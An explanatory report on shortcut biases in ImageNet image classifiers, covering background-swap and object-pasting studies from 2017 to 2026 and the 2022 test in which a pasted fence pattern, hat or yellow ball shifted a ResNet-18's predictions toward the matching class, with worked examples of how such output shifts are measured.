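# Shortcut cues in ImageNet classifiers: tennis balls, cowboy hats and chainlink fences

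## What a shortcut cue is in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one category from a fixed list. A cue is anything visible in the photograph that the classifier may use to pick the category, such as an object, a pattern, a texture or the background. Some cues are part of the thing being classified, as ears and fur are part of a dog, while others just tend to appear in the same pictures. A classifier has a shortcut bias if it leans toward one category whenever a certain cue is present, whatever the picture's main subject. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) pasted a chain-like pattern, a hat or a yellow ball onto photographs and found that the answers of a classifier trained on the ImageNet dataset shifted toward "chainlink fence", "cowboy hat" and "tennis ball", respectively.

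### ImageNet and its labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs arranged by the concepts of WordNet, a lexical database of English. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). This report concerns ImageNet-1k, a subset that the organisers fixed for a yearly competition. It has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. It also has 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private. No class contains another, but some are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

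Each image carries one label. The organisers collected candidate images by querying search engines for each class, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a batch of images with the definition of one class and marked those that contained an object of that class. The organisers encouraged workers to accept images regardless of clutter or the number of objects in them, and included an image if a convincing majority agreed. The labels are very good by this standard. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors. But the label "tennis ball" means only that people found a tennis ball somewhere in the picture, which may also show other things and may not have the ball as its main subject.

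### From pixels to a prediction

A classifier receives a photograph as an array of numbers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks, which take in a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers. The network outputs 1,000 numbers, one score (or "logit") for each class.

The simplest way to turn pixel values into class scores is a weighted sum. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give an example with four pixels and three classes. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The class "cat" has a weight for each pixel (0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0) and a constant of 1.1. Multiplying each pixel value by its weight, then adding the results and the constant, gives a cat score of −96.8. The class "dog" has weights of 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and a constant of 3.2, which give a score of 437.9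 for the same image. Training adjusts the weights until the right class tends to get the highest score.

A deep network puts many layers of computation in front of this sum. They turn the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the features, and only the last layer does the weighing. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of class $k$ for an image $x$ as

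$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j + b_k$$

where $\phi(x)_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that class $k$ gives it and $b_k$ is a constant. Nobody decides in advance what the features respond to. Suppose training produces one that takes a high value when something round and yellow is in view, and gives it a large positive weight for "tennis ball". Then every picture with something round and yellow in it gets a push toward "tennis ball", and other evidence has to outweigh that push.

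A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$s_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $s_k$. If the scores are 4 for "dog", 3 for "tennis ball" and 1 for "ship", softmax gives "dog" about 71% and "tennis ball" about 26%. Adding 2 to the tennis ball score raises "tennis ball" to 72% and lowers "dog" to 27%, even though the dog score is unchanged. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so a standard ImageNet classifier cannot output "none of these" or "both".

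A 95% probability for "tennis ball" is best read as a sign that the class scored far above the other 999, rather than as a 95% chance that the label is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found, on several tasks, that the confidence of modern networks does not match how often they are right. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) traces overconfidence to the usual training objective, which keeps widening the gap between the top score and the rest.

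Test accuracy is the share of held-out images whose predicted class matches the label. The competition's test labels are secret, so researchers mostly compute it on the 50,000 validation images. The 18-layer ResNet of He and colleagues had an accuracy of 72.12% on these images when they averaged its predictions over ten crops of each one. Salman and colleagues used the same architecture for most of their experiments but trained their own copies.

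The output distribution is the share of a set of images that the classifier assigns to each class, regardless of their labels. On the validation set, a perfect classifier would assign 0.1% of the images to each of the thousand classes. If all 50,000 images were changed in the same way and the classifier then assigned 5,000 of them to "tennis ball", that class's share would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The change to the images is called a visual intervention, and the difference between the output distributions before and after it is called the output shift.

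Fine-tuning means adapting an already trained network (the source model) to a new problem (the target task). People with a small dataset often do this because training on more than a million images gives a network features that are useful for other tasks. In fixed-feature fine-tuning, they replace the last layer with a new one that has the right number of classes and train only that layer. In full-network fine-tuning, they train all the weights. CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, is a common target task.

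### Why training rewards any cue that works

Classifiers are usually trained using the cross-entropy as the measure of how wrong the network is. For a single image it is $-\ln s_y$, where $y$ is the class on the label. In the example above, if the label was "tennis ball", the cross-entropy falls from 1.35 to 0.33 when the tennis ball score goes up by 2. The formula contains only the label and the probabilities, so the cross-entropy falls by the same amount whether the score went up because of the felt and the curved seam, a racket, or the green of a court.

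Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this into a definition. For a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and it is useful to the degree that it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

Standard training uses any feature that helps predict the label and makes no other distinction between features. People may think of ears and a tail as the obvious way to recognise a dog but, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, training gives them no priority over other features that predict the label equally well.

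In one experiment, researchers picked a new class for each training image and altered the image, too slightly for a person to notice, until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class. To a person, the resulting dataset looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs under "cat", for example. A network trained only on this dataset still reached good accuracy on the original, unaltered test images, because it had learned patterns that were invisible to people but helped predict the labels. A chain pattern or a bird feeder is easy to see, but the cross-entropy loss does not distinguish between visible and invisible patterns.

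This explains why a network *can* learn a cue that people would reject as a reason, but not why it would rely on that cue when the proper evidence is also in the picture. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects several explanations from the literature. Its running example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds, trained on photographs in which most waterbirds are on water. The background may be easier to learn than the bird. The bird may also be the noisier signal, because it is half hidden or in an odd pose, so that the water is the better predictor within the training data. And a very large network can memorise the few landbirds photographed in front of a lake, so it no longer has to learn what a landbird looks like to classify them correctly. The survey adds that networks sometimes rely on shortcuts even when they are not easier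 to learn, so ease of learning cannot be the full explanation.

Some correlations exist in the world as well as in the dataset, such as the one between waterbirds and water. A dataset's makers can also introduce correlations by accident, for instance if one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them.

### Two definitions

A shortcut is usually defined as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. The definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which reaches it by narrowing down the possible rules. Only some rules that map images to classes fit the training images, and only some of those also work on new images from the same source, which is what a standard benchmark tests. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the benchmark but fail on images that differ systematically from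 the training set.

Their example is a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learns to separate them almost perfectly, and does just as well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers move the shapes to other positions, its performance drops to random guessing, because it had learned only where the shapes were. At least three rules would have worked on the original layout: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the training data favours shape. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, could not have learned this particular shortcut, because its design prevents it from using position in this way.

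Three of the same researchers restated the argument for a wider audience in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* and applied it to ImageNet. They wrote that many ImageNet objects can be identified equally well by background or texture, so a classifier can score highly on the benchmark without recognising the object.

This definition depends on what people intend. A rule "fails" on the rearranged stars only because people wanted a classifier of shapes, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging. The 2024 survey makes the same point with its bird example. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant evidence and the bird would be the shortcut. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) studied how researchers decide that a correlation is bad. They began with 65 papers and found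 very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, would not be used by a human, or could do harm. These objections often coincide, but a cue can be reliable on new data and still be one that a person would not use.

The working notion in the MIT paper of 2022 leaves intention out. Salman and colleagues start from a linear classifier, the kind in the four-pixel example, with a list of weights $w$. They call a direction $v$ in the space of inputs a bias if $|w^\top v|$ is large. To see what this means, add $v$ to an image $x$ and compare the scores:

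$$w^\top (x + v) - w^\top x = w^\top v$$

The image $x$ has dropped out of the formula, so adding $v$ changes the score by the same amount for every image. In the four-pixel example, the dog weight of the third pixel is 2.1, so brightening that pixel by 10 adds 21 to the dog score of any image. A deep network is not linear, so the effect of a pasted ball depends on the rest of the picture. The formula motivates the ImageNet experiments but doesn't describe the network used in them. For those experiments, the researchers picked features that they associated with a class and could easily overlay on a picture, then checked whether the overlay changed the output distribution.

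This kind of sensitivity is easier to measure than a mismatch with someone's intention, but finding it is a much weaker criticism of a classifier. A good dog classifier is highly sensitive to dog faces, which is also a bias under this definition.

### The tennis ball and the bird feeder

A class-object cue is, or looks like, the object the class is named after, such as a yellow ball for the class "tennis ball". A co-occurring cue is something else that often appears with the class object, such as a bird feeder for the class "hummingbird".

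Neuhaus and colleagues write that "a proper definition of spurious features is difficult", but their definition separates the two cases quite well. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain the cue. The cue is a correlated feature if it often appears with the object but also appears in some images without it, so that $S \setminus C_k$ is not empty. It becomes spurious once the classifier learns it as a feature of the class. This is not necessarily a fault, since people also use context, and a feeder is a fair reason to look for a hummingbird. They call a cue "harmful" only if it makes the classifier predict the class by itself, with no object of that class in the image, and they found that the feeder does this.

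Under the same definition, a tennis ball can't be a spurious feature of the class "tennis ball", because every image with the feature also contains the class object, so $S \setminus C_k$ is empty. The cue has to be described more loosely to count as spurious. Salman and colleagues describe a "circular yellow shape", which could be many things other than a tennis ball. Likewise, not every hat is a cowboy hat, and a chain-like pattern could be a drawing of a fence or a piece of jewellery. One has to look at the pasted images to tell how far they showed these looser cues rather than the class objects themselves.

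All three of the MIT cues are class-object cues, and much of the later argument about them depends on this. If a classifier answers "tennis ball" to a picture of a dog with a tennis ball pasted on it, it has missed the dog, but there is a tennis ball in the picture. Answering "hummingbird" to a picture of an empty feeder is wrong on any reading, because there is no hummingbird.

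## Early tests with swapped backgrounds and inserted objects, 2017 to 2021

A cue can appear with an object in thousands of photographs without a classifier using it. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups tested which cues classifiers use by blacking out objects, pasting them into other scenes, swapping backgrounds and rendering whole scenes on a computer. They tested the networks of the time, the oldest from 2012, so their scores provide little evidence of how well current models do.

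### Recognition without the object

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (preprint 2016, conference paper 2017), Zhu, Xie and Yuille removed the object from ImageNet pictures and kept its surroundings. They blacked out every pixel inside ImageNet's bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where the labelled object is. They did this to all 50,000 validation images. For training, they left out pictures in which the object took up more than half of the frame, which left 289,031. They then trained AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, on these backgrounds alone.

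This network classified 14.41% of the blacked-out validation images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, so the backgrounds in ImageNet carry information about the label. But the network had only backgrounds to learn from, and an ordinary classifier might not use them. An AlexNet trained on normal photographs got only 3.83% of the same blacked-out images right. It scored 58.19% on normal images and 50.73% when the researchers cropped each image to the object.

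It's hard to tell from these numbers how much the ordinary network used context. Its training images had no black rectangles, so it may have failed on the blacked-out pictures because they looked strange, and 3.83% could be too low. Cropping removes the background but also makes the object larger in the frame. The 14.41% may reflect more than the background, because a black rectangle shows the size and proportions of the object it hides.

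Zhu and colleagues also tested people. They merged the thousand classes into 127, so that volunteers could remember them all, and gave the volunteers 256 images. On backgrounds alone, people got 18.36% right and AlexNet got 41.65%. On images cropped to the object, people got 81.25% and AlexNet got 75.32%. The researchers concluded that people pay more attention to the object and networks put more weight on context. The background comparison is a bit unfair to the volunteers, because the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of images with the objects blacked out.

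### Pasting an object into a scene

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, did the reverse, keeping the scene and adding an object. They tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and give each box its own class and confidence score. The detectors had been trained on COCO, a Microsoft dataset of everyday scenes with outlines of the objects in them. In the title example, the researchers cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a living room at various positions. The detector often missed the elephant, and at one position it labelled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

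To see how common this was, the researchers moved a pasted object across each of 29 images in steps of five pixels, leaving all other pixels unchanged. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes to the ones it had drawn on the unedited image, and counted the position as "affected" if the average overlap was below a threshold. With a lenient threshold of 0.5, 20.6% of positions were affected. Much of this came from the pasted object covering other things. When the researchers counted only positions where it covered none of the objects the detector had originally found, the share fell to 4.5%. With a threshold of 0.99, which also catches small shifts of a box, the share was 22.4% even without any covering.

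Why would an object affect the detection of something it doesn't touch? Rosenfeld and colleagues offered several explanations, and their design couldn't separate them:

- Pasting leaves abrupt edges that natural photographs don't have.
- An elephant and a book may never have appeared together in the training images. This can't be the whole story, because copying an object to another place within the same photograph also changed the detections.
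- Detectors delete boxes that overlap too much with a stronger one. If the pasted object hides the stronger one, a deleted box can come back, and the change can spread from there.
- The features that a detector uses for one object also take in pixels from around it.

They thought the last of these was probably the root cause, and illustrated it with a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that weren't cat, the label became "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". This is good evidence that surrounding pixels affected that cat's label, but it is only one image. Since the researchers chose most of their pasted objects at random, the experiments don't show which objects push a detector toward which classes.

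*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) studied InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, and included a test with a baseball pasted onto a picture of a whale. The researchers recorded the values of the network's hidden features on patches from a million training images, grouped similar sets of values, and generated a synthetic picture for each group, showing roughly what the network responds to. Laid out on a plane, these pictures form an "activation atlas". The researchers could also filter the atlas to show what raises the score of one class relative to another.

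When Carter and colleagues compared a network's features for "grey whale" and "great white shark", a picture of one shark feature looked like the stitching on a baseball. Apparently, the network used the same feature for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. So they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. A small ball changed the prediction to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Carter (2019) called this a "shortcut" in a Google blog post about the work.

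For the class "baseball", the ball is a class-object cue. Its link to "great white shark" is stranger, because a baseball only happens to resemble part of a shark and doesn't tend to appear in pictures of sharks. Another of their examples used a more typical co-occurring cue. They pasted noodles onto a picture of a frying pan, hoping to push the prediction toward "wok", because they suspected that the training set had more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. This patch was less effective at lowering the score for the original class.

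They then tried ten patches on 1,000 images each from the class they wanted to change. The prediction switched to the intended class for about two in five images, or about one in two when they chose the best corner and the most effective size. They also ran patches of random noise for comparison, because covering part of a picture might be enough to lose the original class. The success rate doesn't show how common such cues are, because the researchers tested only one network and had chosen promising patches from the atlas. They noted that many of its pictures may have no such effect.

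### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough of the background studies. It pooled 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) because too few images had bounding boxes to keep the original classes. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. Random guessing among the nine classes scores 11.1%.

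The researchers kept only images with exactly one bounding box. They used an algorithm called GrabCut to separate the object's pixels from those around it, then went through the test images by hand to remove bad cut-outs. To get a background without an object, they took the largest strip of the picture outside the box and tiled copies of it over where the object had been. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing parts of an image because such a network might have learned to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect, which would bring back the information they were trying to remove.

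They recombined these pieces into seven edited versions of the dataset. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network) trained in three different ways. The "larger set" has about four times as many unedited photographs as ImageNet-9, from the same classes.

| Test images | What they show | Trained on the larger set | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
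|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unedited photograph | 96.3 | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| Mixed-Same | Object on a background from its own class | 89.9 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Mixed-Rand | Object on a background from a random class | 75.6 | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Mixed-Next | Object on a background from the next class in the list | 71.2 | 48.8 | 71.1 |
| Only-FG | Object on black | 84.1 | 63.2 | 74.9 |
| No-FG | Background with a black silhouette of the object | 55.8 | 42.2 | 26.7 |
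| Only-BG-B | Background with a black rectangle | 34.0 | 32.9 | 15.3 |
| Only-BG-T | Background with the rectangle tiled over | 43.6 | 40.5 | 14.6 |

One might want to measure the effect of the background by subtracting the accuracy on Mixed-Rand from the accuracy on the original photographs. But the Mixed-Rand images have also gone through cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background. Mixed-Same images have been through the same process, so Xiao and colleagues defined the background gap as

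$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

The gap is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 percentage points for the ResNet-50 trained on the larger set. Its accuracy also fell 6.4 points between the original photographs and the Mixed-Same images, whose backgrounds still belonged to the right class. Without the Mixed-Same images, that loss would also have looked like an effect of misleading backgrounds.

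The five architectures that the researchers trained on the larger set had gaps of 13 to 22 points. Networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps of 6 to 14 points, with the ResNet-50 at 6.0. The researchers tested two possible reasons for the difference: that telling apart a thousand classes makes a network rely more on the object, and that more data helps. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes barely changed it. The researchers left the cause open.

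The background-only scores look more dramatic than the gap, but they have the same weakness as those of Zhu and colleagues, whose black rectangles Xiao and colleagues criticised. As a check, Xiao and colleagues tested a network trained only on objects against black. It had no backgrounds to learn from but still got about 23% on the background-only images. They attribute this to the outline of the removed rectangle, which remains recognisable and shows how big the object was. So part of the 43.6% in the table probably comes from the size of the object rather than the scenery.

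Xiao and colleagues also reported that the networks trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background for about 35% of the test images. They counted an image if the network classified the full photograph correctly but failed on the Mixed-Rand version. This includes failures caused by rough cut-outs, so 35% is likely an overestimate. The background caused errors in far fewer unedited photographs. For about 3% of images, the network misclassified the photograph in the same way as its background alone, but recognised the object on a random background.

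The paper's most quoted number comes from backgrounds chosen to mislead. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. This is a worst case over many attempts, not an error rate to expect in use. The most misleading insect background made the classifier label 52% of the non-insect objects "insect", and at least one insect background had this effect on 66.55% of them. A few backgrounds were far more misleading than the rest. Those few pictures must contain an unusually strong cue for "insect", but the experiment doesn't show what it is.

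Training on Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds are unrelated to the label, removed nearly all of the dependence on backgrounds. The resulting network did about equally well on matching, random and mismatched backgrounds (last column of the table). But its accuracy on the original photographs, where backgrounds help, was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for the network trained on those photographs.

Evidence from 2020 on whether better classifiers would solve the problem by themselves was fairly encouraging. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but their accuracy on the mixed images rose faster, and the gap tended to shrink.

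This reliance on backgrounds hasn't disappeared since. Piekarek and Szyc (2025), in *ImageNet-BG*, released a benchmark that puts ImageNet objects on photographs of other places, on textures and on plain or noisy backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, put objects on backgrounds from increasingly distant classes, rather than only on matching or random ones. They treated two classes as close if ten existing classifiers gave similar weights to the features of both. All 35 models they tested became less accurate with distance, losing roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant backgrounds. With the object painted out of the image, six representative models still averaged 13.3% accuracy over the full thousand classes. A neural network did the painting under human supervision, so the worry about insects on flowers applies here to some extent.

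In all of these studies, "background" means everything that isn't the labelled object. It can include grass, sky, a person's hand or a bird feeder, and swapping the background replaces all of it at once.

### Rendering the scene instead

Pasting also limits which changes are possible. A cut-out object keeps the lighting and viewing angle of its original photograph, and researchers can't rotate it or fill it with something. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, avoided these limits with software that places a three-dimensional model of an object in a virtual environment and renders a realistic image using the open-source program Blender. The user specifies what should vary, such as the object's orientation, its surface, the environment or the camera's zoom, and the software renders the combinations and records the classifier's answers. Everything else in the scene stays the same,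 and the images have no pasted edges because the changes are made before rendering.

They tested a ResNet-18 with an ImageNet accuracy of 69.8%, using models of objects from 16 classes. One experiment put a coffee mug into 408 environments. The classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains and worst with indoor and city scenes, the opposite of what would be expected if it relied on typical surroundings. The likely reason is clutter, since accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. A background can therefore hurt recognition without being associated with any particular wrong class. This is less of a problem for the gap in ImageNet-9, where the matching and random backgrounds come from the same pool of pictures and should be about equally cluttered on average.

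Varying two factors together also revealed failures that varying either one alone would have missed. For example, the classifier was generally very accurate on an orange at double zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one sunlit mountain scene.

The classifier was less accurate on the mug when its inside was visible, and the researchers noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee. They wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered it from viewpoints that showed the inside. The prediction stayed the same for all liquids at only 20.7% of these viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, while adding water shifted its answers toward "bucket" and adding milk shifted them toward "cup" or "pill bottle". Coffee is a co-occurring cue here. The mug, room and camera were identical in each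 comparison, which would be very difficult to do well by cutting and pasting images.

Leclerc and colleagues built a virtual copy of a real studio to check whether the classifier was just reacting to computer graphics. For each of several objects, they picked five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, recreated them in the real room and photographed them with a phone. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement should have been around 50% if results on the renderings did not predict results on the photographs. It was below 85% for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill.

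This supports the method in general, but the mug is a weak example. On a plain white background and in an easy pose, the classifier recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for real photographs of the class. When a classifier recognises an object this rarely, many kinds of small change may alter its answer. The method also takes a lot of work to extend, because every new object needs a three-dimensional model, and 16 classes are a small part of ImageNet's thousand.

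### From context to a named cue

By 2021 there was plenty of evidence that context changes ImageNet classifiers' answers, but very little on which cue pushes them toward which class. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of whole backgrounds on nine broad classes. Leclerc and colleagues isolated a single cue, coffee, but only inside one mug. The baseball test linked a specific cue to a specific class, but the researchers pasted the baseball only onto whales. Their result doesn't show whether it would push any picture, such as one of a teapot or a dog, toward "great white shark", or only pictures that already look a little like a shark.

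Telling these apart requires adding the same cue to pictures of all thousand classes and counting how often the model predicts each class, as Salman and colleagues did in 2022.

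## The 2022 test with a fence pattern, a hat and a tennis ball

Salman and colleagues ran this test as part of a larger study of whether a network keeps its biases after fine-tuning on another dataset. Earlier in the paper, they created a bias themselves by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs before training a network on them. That bias was artificial, so in the last part of the paper they looked for cues that a network had learned from the unaltered dataset.

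The researchers chose these three cues by hand and wanted ones that were easy to overlay on a picture. Fog or the light in an aquarium may help a network identify a class just as much, but adding fog to a photograph means changing most of the image. The researchers don't report how many cues they tried. Because the three cues are convenient examples, the test can't show how many of the thousand classes have a cue like this.

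They overlaid each cue on "all the ImageNet images" and compared the network's output distribution before and after. They call this a counterfactual experiment because it shows how the network would have classified each picture if it had contained the cue.

| Cue | What the researchers call the edit | Class that gained |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-like pattern | Chainlink fence intervention | "chainlink fence" |
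| Hat | Hat intervention | "cowboy hat" |
| Circular yellow shape | Tennis ball intervention | "tennis ball" |

In each case the predictions moved toward the class that the researchers had associated with the cue. ImageNet also has many classes for objects similar to the cues, including chains, chain mail and picket fences, sombreros and bonnets, and golf balls, baseballs and croquet balls.

Salman and colleagues present the results as bar charts and give no percentages in the text, though they call the fence pattern and the yellow shape "strong predictive features" for their classes. According to one caption, the network is more likely to predict "chainlink fence" "whenever" the image has a chain-like pattern. The test doesn't show this for every image, because it measured a share over a whole set, which could come out the same even if the pattern had no effect on many of them. In the caption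 of the tennis ball figure, Salman and colleagues mistakenly call the pasted cue a "chain-like pattern", apparently copied from the fence figure, but they make clear elsewhere that they mean the ball.

### The network and the missing details

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet for 16 epochs, or passes through the training images. This was a short run, and with fast data-loading software, training an ImageNet network took them about an hour on a single graphics card. They used the standard cross-entropy loss and, as is usual, randomly cropped the training images and mirrored some of them. Nothing in this recipe favours tennis balls, so the network must have learned any bias toward that class from the photographs and their labels.

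The appendix lists random cropping for testing as well as training. This may be a mistake, since researchers normally test on a fixed central crop. If the appendix is accurate, the network's prediction could change between two runs on the same unedited picture. And if the researchers cropped after pasting, a random crop could cut a pasted ball out of the picture or enlarge it until it fills the frame.

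Salman and colleagues published their code, but their paper doesn't give the position, size or transparency of each cue. They also don't specify whether "all the ImageNet images" means the validation images or the training images. The network has already learned the right labels for the training images, so a pasted cue would probably change fewer answers on those.

### What pasting does to the pixels

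The usual way to overlay a cue requires a picture of the cue, a mask that marks where it goes, and an opacity. Let $x_i$ be the value of pixel $i$ in the photograph and $c_i$ its value in the picture of the cue. The mask $m_i$ is 1 where the cue covers the photograph and 0 everywhere else. With an opacity $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the edited image $T(x)$ has the pixel values

$$T(x)_i = (1 - \alpha m_i)\,x_i + \alpha m_i\,c_i$$

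Only the pixels inside the mask change. Full opacity replaces the photograph there with the added picture, and lower opacity mixes the two. For example, a pixel with the value 40 in the photograph and 220 in the picture of the ball becomes 220 at full opacity and 130 at half opacity.

So pasting adds the cue and also removes whatever was underneath. In a linear classifier one can write these effects as two separate sums. At full opacity, the score of class $k$ changes by

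$$f_k(T(x)) - f_k(x) = \sum_i m_i w_{ki} c_i \;-\; \sum_i m_i w_{ki} x_i$$

The sum with $c_i$ is the ball's own contribution, which is the same for every photograph. The sum with $x_i$ is what the hidden pixels had contributed, which varies between photographs. Salman and colleagues start from a definition of bias, $|w^\top v|$, that involves only adding something to the image. Their ImageNet test also hides part of the image, so it doesn't quite measure that quantity.

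### Measuring the output shift

Let $C(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for image $x$. The measurement then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on every unedited image and record $C(x)$.
2. Make the edited version $T(x)$ of every image, using the same cue.
3. Run the same network on the edited images and record $C(T(x))$.
4. For each class $k$, compute the share $p_k$ of images with $C(x) = k$ and the share $q_k$ with $C(T(x)) = k$.
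5. Subtract. The shift toward class $k$ is $q_k - p_k$.

With a thousand classes, this gives a thousand shifts, which always add up to zero. To summarise them in one number, one can use the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

It is 0 if every class keeps its share and 1 if the network predicts none of the same classes before and after. The sum is halved because an image that moves from one class to another counts twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

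Salman and colleagues show the distributions but don't compute such a summary, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone pastes a yellow ball onto all 50,000 validation images, and "tennis ball" rises from 0.1% to 30% of predictions. "Lemon" also rises slightly, and none of the other 998 classes rises at all.

| Class (invented numbers) | Before | After | Shift in percentage points |
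|---|---|---|---|
| "tennis ball" | 50 images (0.1%) | 15,000 images (30.0%) | +29.9 |
| "lemon" | 50 images (0.1%) | 1,050 images (2.1%) | +2.0 |
| The other 998 classes | 49,900 images (99.8%) | 33,950 images (67.9%) | −31.9 |

The total variation distance is half of 29.9 + 2.0 + 31.9, which is 31.9 percentage points, or 0.319. This equals the sum of all the gains, so it includes the 2.0-point gain for "lemon" as well as the 29.9-point gain for "tennis ball". Showing that a ball makes the network predict "tennis ball" requires the 29.9-point figure, because the total variation distance would be just as large if the ball had shifted all 31.9 points to "teapot".

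Another possible summary is the entropy of the output distribution, which Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, plotted when they blacked out parts of ImageNet pictures. The standard formula is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Entropy is highest when the network predicts all classes equally often, which for a thousand classes gives $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$. If 30% of the predictions were "tennis ball" and the rest were spread evenly over the other classes, entropy would fall to about 5.45. A fall in entropy shows that predictions have become more concentrated but, like the total variation distance, doesn't show which classes they favor.

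### Counting changed predictions image by image

The shares $p_k$ and $q_k$ don't show which images' predictions changed. Suppose an edit turns 1,000 predictions of "Siberian husky" into "malamute" and another 1,000 predictions of "malamute" into "Siberian husky". Both classes keep their shares, so the total variation distance is zero even though 2,000 predictions changed.

Detecting this requires comparing $C(x)$ with $C(T(x))$ for each image separately. The share of images for which the two differ is at least the total variation distance, because each changed prediction lowers one class's count by one and raises another's by one, which adds at most $1/N$ to the distance among $N$ images. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the distance but still count toward the share of changed predictions.

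In the invented example, at least 15,950 of the 50,000 predictions must have changed. The real number could be a good deal higher. Here is one set of paired counts that would produce exactly the totals above:

| Before and after (invented numbers) | Images |
|---|---|
| Another class, then "tennis ball" | 14,980 |
| "tennis ball", then another class | 30 |
| "tennis ball" both times | 20 |
| Another class, then "lemon" | 1,000 |
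| Changes among the other 998 classes | 6,000 |
| Any other class both times | 27,970 |

In this version, the edit changed 22,010 predictions, or 44%. Of the 50 pictures that the network originally classified as "tennis ball", 30 no longer received that label, perhaps because the pasted ball covered the real one or made the scene look odd. The net increase of 14,950 "tennis ball" predictions does not show these losses. The 6,000 changes among the other classes have no obvious connection with tennis balls, and a brown patch might also have caused many of them by hiding a dog's face. A paired count is therefore more complete than the shift toward one class, but less specific to the cue.

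Salman and colleagues do use a paired measure for the yellow square that they planted themselves. They call it the attack success rate, a term from research on attackers who tamper with training data:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[\,C(T(x)) \ne y \mid C(x) = y\,]$$

Here $y$ is the label of the image. The formula gives the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong once the square is added. It leaves out images that the network already got wrong, such as those of the husky that it took for a malamute. It treats all errors alike, so a dog misclassified as a tennis ball counts the same as a dog misclassified as a teapot. For the fence, the hat and the ball, the researchers reported output distributions instead. These are better suited to linking a cue with a class, but they don't show how many predictions each overlay disrupted.

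### What makes a shift reliable

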